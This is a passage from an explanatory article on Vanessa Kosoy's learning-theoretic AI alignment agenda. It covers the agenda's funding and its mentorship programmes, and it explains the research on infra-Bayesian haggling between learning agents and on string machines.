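At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), several evaluators estimate how valuable a grant to each applicant would be. The procedure favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them mildly like, which should suit an agenda that few people understand. Even so, the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) has no entry for CORAL or either ALTER. The SFF money that Kosoy mentions must have come from another round or from a grant missing from that list.

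In 2024, a panel that included Mowshowitz recommended $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research directions and $213,000 for the Topos Institute, so the evaluators did not object to mathematical research as such. Mowshowitz listed both alongside Kosoy's group in his surveys.

### Grants and gaps

At least one grant for work on the agenda went to someone outside Kosoy's organizations. The Center on Long-Term Risk funded Paul Rapoport's independent work on how infra-Bayesian agents behave in population games, which is one of the research directions in Kosoy's 2023 article.

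The table lists the funding for which there is a named source. A dash marks an amount that the source does not give.

| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, before CORAL | MIRI | Kosoy | — | Petillo |
| 2020 | LTFF | Kosoy | $100,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2022–2023 | ALTER (prize) | No winner | $50,000 offered, none paid | ALTER |
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | ALTER | $339,900, not all necessarily for the agenda | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
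| Undated | Center on Long-Term Risk | Paul Rapoport | — | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| One year, probably 2024 or later | ARIA, donor lottery and SFF | CORAL | — | Kosoy |
| The same year | LTFF and MIRI | Kosoy | — | Kosoy |
| Undated | Donors on Manifund | CORAL | $0 | Kosoy |

Adding up these amounts would not give the agenda's cost. The two grants with published figures total $439,900, but ALTER may have spent part of its share on other things, and the $400,000 that CORAL spent in one year may include money from earlier grants.

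The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), another British government body, lists learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project. On its *Learning Theory* page, AISI says it aims to understand how the training process and a system's built-in preferences for some solutions over others affect the system's behaviour in new situations. For example, a model might do well on its training objective but act unsafely outside training. This aim overlaps with Kosoy's hope that compositional learning theory will explain how deep learning generalizes, but AISI is not among the funders she names.

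## Mentorship programmes, collaborators and what they produced

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argued, against Nate Soares, that more researchers would speed up her programme because it had plenty of "shovel-ready" problems to give them. She tried to recruit researchers on this basis.

Whether Kosoy was right depends partly on how much of her time it takes to train newcomers. If ten problems are independent and each takes a trained researcher a year, ten researchers can solve them all in one year, while one researcher would need ten. But if training a newcomer takes two months of her time, training six a year leaves her no time for research.

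### Attempts to train researchers

Kosoy found new collaborators mainly through MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with a mentor for a few months. By October 2023, scholars from her winter 2022 cohort had published at least three pieces of work, and one scholar had taken a long-term position working on the agenda. That scholar was probably Gergely Szűcs, whom ALTER's American sister programme hired.

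She joined that winter's MATS programme at the last moment and announced a new track there on October 31, 2023. She had also planned an internship in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war.

According to *Agent Foundations*, MATS's web page for the track, applicants needed to have proved difficult original theorems, be able to turn a vague idea into rigorous mathematics, and have a background in the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis. They also had to solve a set of mathematical problems, and one reader later wrote that they had no method for solving one of them. Those admitted had a weekly hour-long group call with Kosoy, a shared chat and detailed comments on their drafts. The page linked to Matolcsi's critical review of the agenda. According to MATS, scholars in that winter's programme did their research in Berkeley, and many applied to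 continue it there or in London.

In November 2023, Kosoy published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she had been sending to people privately because she thought it too imperfect to publish. She admitted that she hadn't read every entry in full. The list includes about fifteen textbooks, mostly just selected chapters, on subjects from computational complexity to category theory, followed by papers on reinforcement learning and then the agenda's own work. She later wrote that she kept using the list with her MATS scholars.

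Lectures made the material easier to approach. In October 2024 Kosoy posted recordings of her talks to MATS scholars. Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, edited them and also wrote up the fix for the monotonicity principle. An online course in learning theory followed in January 2025. In October 2025, Szűcs and Alex Flint posted lectures and homework discussions, probably recorded during that course, which cover the standard statistical learning theory a newcomer needs before starting on infra-Bayesianism.

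In February 2025, Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, also proposed a programme of her own for two to four people, running from the end of May to the end of August. Participants would receive a stipend, have weekly calls with her and attend a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science, and strong applicants to have at least one academic paper or something comparable.

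Kosoy soon reported that interest was "modest" and asked people who had decided against applying what had put them off. One reader, Vinayak Pathak, wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, and she added some examples. Another reader wanted to try the online course first. Kosoy eventually cancelled the programme for lack of funding and suggested that people apply to PIBBSS, another organization that trains alignment researchers.

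In January 2026 she invited applications to work with her on the PIBBSS summer fellowship, which offered $4,000 a month and help with housing in London. The requirements were almost the same as in 2025. CORAL might offer exceptional fellows a paid research fellowship afterward, if it had the money.

### Haggling between learners

The best-developed idea from this mentoring concerns how learning agents might come to cooperate. In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, published in May 2024, the MATS scholar Hanna Gabor expanded a draft by Kosoy about infra-Bayesian agents that repeatedly play the same game with each other. Neither agent can model the other exactly, so each uses hypotheses that describe only part of the other's behaviour.

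In Gabor's version, a hypothesis is a finite-state machine. For each state and each action the agent might take, it lists the moves the other players could make in reply. It assigns these moves no probabilities, so a single move outside the list refutes it. The value of a hypothesis is the average reward the agent can guarantee if the hypothesis is true.

Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses and a prior over them, then does the following:

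1. Find the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the highest value.
3. Draw one of them at random according to the prior.
4. Work out the best policy if it is true.
5. Follow that policy until something refutes the hypothesis, then go back to step 1.

Each agent is optimistic in the same way as Kosoy's bandit algorithm. It demands the most it still considers possible, and lowers its demand only when experience forces it to. It also has one hypothesis under which the other agents may do anything. No observation can refute that hypothesis, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

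Take the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards, Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob each begin by demanding 3 points per round, on the hypothesis that the other always cooperates. Both defect, so both hypotheses prove false in the first round. Each then demands slightly less. Alice might suppose that Bob will tolerate her defecting in nine rounds out of ten if she cooperates in the tenth, which would earn her 2.9 points on average. Bob is trying the same thing, so this fails too. If one player averages 2.5, the other can't average more than 1, so they can't both get 2.5. They keep lowering their demands until both ask for 2, which they can both get by always cooperating.

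They still have to start cooperating at the same time. Gabor's solution uses *password hypotheses*. Under each of these, anything may happen while Alice plays a particular sequence of moves, but afterwards Bob will cooperate for as long as she does. No particular password is special, and having many of them gives each player many attempts at the same demand.

Suppose Alice's first password takes three rounds and Bob's takes five. In round 4, Alice cooperates and expects Bob to do the same, but his password requires him to defect. Alice drops her hypothesis and starts a four-round password in round 5. In round 6, Bob expects cooperation, but Alice's new password requires her to defect, so he starts a two-round password in round 7. Both passwords end in round 8. From round 9 on, both players cooperate and each sees what their hypothesis allows, so neither has a reason to try another.

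### What haggling guarantees

Gabor proved that if some hypothesis h in the agent's set is true of the other players, the agent's average reward will approach at least the value of h as the agent becomes more patient. The proof gives a rate:

Average reward ≥ V(h) − 3(1 − γ) · |H| · N² · R

V(h) is the value of h, γ is the discount factor and |H| is the number of hypotheses. N is the largest number of states in any hypothesis, and R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. With 100 hypotheses, at most five states each and a gap of 3 points, the loss is at most 22,500 points, or 0.01 points per round at a horizon of 2.25 million rounds.

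This is because h is never refuted, so the agent never adopts a hypothesis with a lower value. A false hypothesis can't reduce its payoff much either. Whenever play returns to an earlier state of the hypothesis, the agent must have earned roughly the hypothesis's value in the rounds in between. If it had earned less, the other players could have repeated those rounds forever without contradicting the hypothesis, and the hypothesis's value would have been lower. The agent can therefore fall short only in the few rounds outside such loops.

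The theorem requires that the agent can always return to the starting state of any hypothesis it considers. This excludes unforgiving opponents, such as one that cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. An agent that opens by demanding 3 would never earn more than 1 against such an opponent.

The theorem's guarantee is also much weaker than the story about Alice and Bob suggests, because it doesn't guarantee cooperation. If none of Alice's more specific hypotheses is true of Bob, she is left with the one under which he may do anything. The value of that hypothesis is 1, which she gets by always defecting.

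Gabor offers conjectures about cooperation, supported by informal arguments. If a game has only one Pareto-optimal outcome (one where no player can do better without another doing worse), players with enough password hypotheses of varied lengths should almost always find it. In any two-player game, either the players should end up near some Pareto-optimal outcome, or one player should get only what it could guarantee against a hostile opponent while the other does as well as it can given that.

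Which outcome they reach depends on their priors. If Alice has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she gets through them sooner and lowers her demand first. She may then always cooperate while Bob defects in half the rounds, which gives her an average of 1 and him 2.5. If she has far fewer, her demand drops to 1 while his is still high, and they will probably both defect forever. Being somewhat stubborn therefore gets an agent a better deal, but being too stubborn can leave both without one. If the priors favour simple hypotheses, simple agreements are more likely. Gabor compares this to three people who win a prize if they all put the letters A, B and C in the same order. Most will choose ABC.

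With three players, haggling can fail even if everyone behaves as expected. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3 points. They get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

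In another of Gabor's games, each of three players picks a partner. If two players pick each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two players match, everyone gets 1/3. Haggling players hold out for 5/12 until two of them succeed. Before they know who will be left out, each player's expected payoff is 2/3 × 5/12, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 each would get if no two players matched.

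Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian haggling* on the Alignment Forum, noting that she was hardly impartial because she had guided the work. She called the outcome a "haggling equilibrium" and thought it might be key to understanding groups of agents. She knew of similar ideas in earlier research on learners with aspirations, but believed this version was new. She wrote that the argument for it was informal and that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present." Researchers could develop the idea into a theory either by making such an equilibrium a requirement and looking for efficient algorithms that reach it, or by showing that it follows from guarantees one would want for a single agent anyway, such as regret bounds.

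Randomness is one obstacle. If Bob accidentally defects in one round out of a hundred, his first defection refutes the hypothesis that he always cooperates. A more general version would need a statistical test instead of strict refutation. Another obstacle is that the agents stop learning once their finite list of hypotheses has served its purpose. Agents that kept adding hypotheses would occasionally try for a higher reward, which could break the agreement. Gabor hoped they would return to it each time.

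### String machines

Ali Cataltepe, another MATS scholar, worked on finding a frugal language. Many learning algorithms represent the world as an automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. These algorithms take longer to run as the number of states grows, and that number can be enormous even when the automaton is easy to describe.

Suppose you want to check whether a word's length is divisible by each of the first ten primes. An automaton that counts to 2 and starts over needs two states, one that counts to 3 needs three, and so on, for a total of 129 states across ten automata. A single automaton that does all ten checks at once has to track every combination of counts, so it needs about 6.5 billion. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) argue in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* that if machine learning works in environments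 too complex for ordinary automata, it must exploit some structure that saves this space.

String machines, which Kosoy had sketched earlier, keep the parts separate. The basic part is a *transducer*, an automaton that produces output as it reads. It may also receive extra inputs, which it can insert into its output without reading them. A string machine is a set of transducers connected in a diagram, with the outputs of some feeding into others. The definitions use category theory, a general mathematical language for things that can be joined end to end, so the connections can carry more than strings of letters.

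It can even be another string machine. A component called the *meta-vertex* runs a machine that a transducer has just built. A transducer could build a transducer that builds a third, and so on, so Cataltepe and Kosoy arrange the machines in levels to ensure that the process eventually stops.

This lets a string machine recognize palindromes, which an ordinary automaton can't do for words of any length because it would have to store the whole first half of the word. The string machine can read "level" and build a checker for each letter, placing each new checker in front of the earlier ones. It then runs the chain on the same word. Each checker removes the first remaining letter if it matches, and the word is a palindrome if no letters are left. With "lever", the first checker is for r but the first letter is l, so the checker rejects the word. Cataltepe conjectured that string machines without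 a meta-vertex can recognize only the sets of words that ordinary automata can.

The flexibility makes running time harder to control. A transducer that writes every letter twice is fast, but thirty of them in a row turn one letter into about a billion. Cataltepe and Kosoy give every piece of input and output a *degree*, a whole number that measures its size and adds up when pieces are joined, and they limit how a transducer can change it. Under these limits, a transducer with finitely many states produces output at most proportional to its inputs, and further conditions keep a string machine's total work polynomial in the number of transducers. For example, if only ten transducers out of 1,024 double their input and the rest leave its length unchanged, the output is at most 1,024 times as long as the input.

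Kosoy called this "a rather elegant method" of accounting for running time. The results cover only deterministic machines, though, and an agent's hypotheses usually involve chance. They are about how long a string machine takes to run, so it is still unknown whether an agent could learn one efficiently from experience.

### Who stayed

Some of Kosoy's scholars had also drafted a paper on compositional polytope-MDPs, her most developed candidate for a frugal language, and in December 2024 she hoped they would finish it in 2025. Brittany Gelb published an introduction to infra-Bayesianism in 2025 that made the subject easier to learn than the 2020 posts had.

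The longest-lasting collaboration is between Kosoy and Appel. According to the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, Appel co-wrote the 2016 paper on estimators, and he was first author of the 2025 paper on regret bounds. Kosoy and Appel were the whole team at CORAL when Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third researcher.

Szűcs is the clearest example of an outsider who stayed for a while. After the work on quantum mechanics, Szűcs moved to hidden rewards and was still studying them in December 2024. Szűcs, Gabor and Cataltepe were not on the CORAL team that Kosoy described to donors, though Szűcs has helped teach learning theory to alignment researchers. Ogren has contributed proofs as well as editing. Matolcsi ended his fellowship with the review that criticized the theory.

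### Did adding researchers help?

Kosoy was right that the problems can be worked on separately. Gabor's work on haggling and Cataltepe's on string machines did not depend on each other, and each produced something in a few months that Kosoy considered valuable. Haggling did not yet exist as an approach when she wrote her 2023 overview.

But both projects began with Kosoy's own ideas, and she supervised them. In the programme she planned for 2025, a typical participant would likewise take an existing idea and explain it in more detail or more rigorously, perhaps with some basic proofs. That saves her from writing up every idea herself, but she still has to supply the ideas and check the results. The main theorems of 2024 and 2025 came from her and Appel, who were both working on the agenda before any of the programmes started.

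There were also few places. Even if Kosoy had filled all four in 2025, three months from each participant would have added only one person-year of work, some of it spent learning the background. In December 2024 she still considered the number of competent researchers the bottleneck, but a few months later a lack of money stopped her from training more.

This record suggests that having problems ready to hand out is not enough. Kosoy needs people who can choose a problem and solve it without a draft from her, and only Appel has kept doing that for years. The record doesn't refute Soares, because the agenda never had enough trained people at once to show whether their work accumulates.
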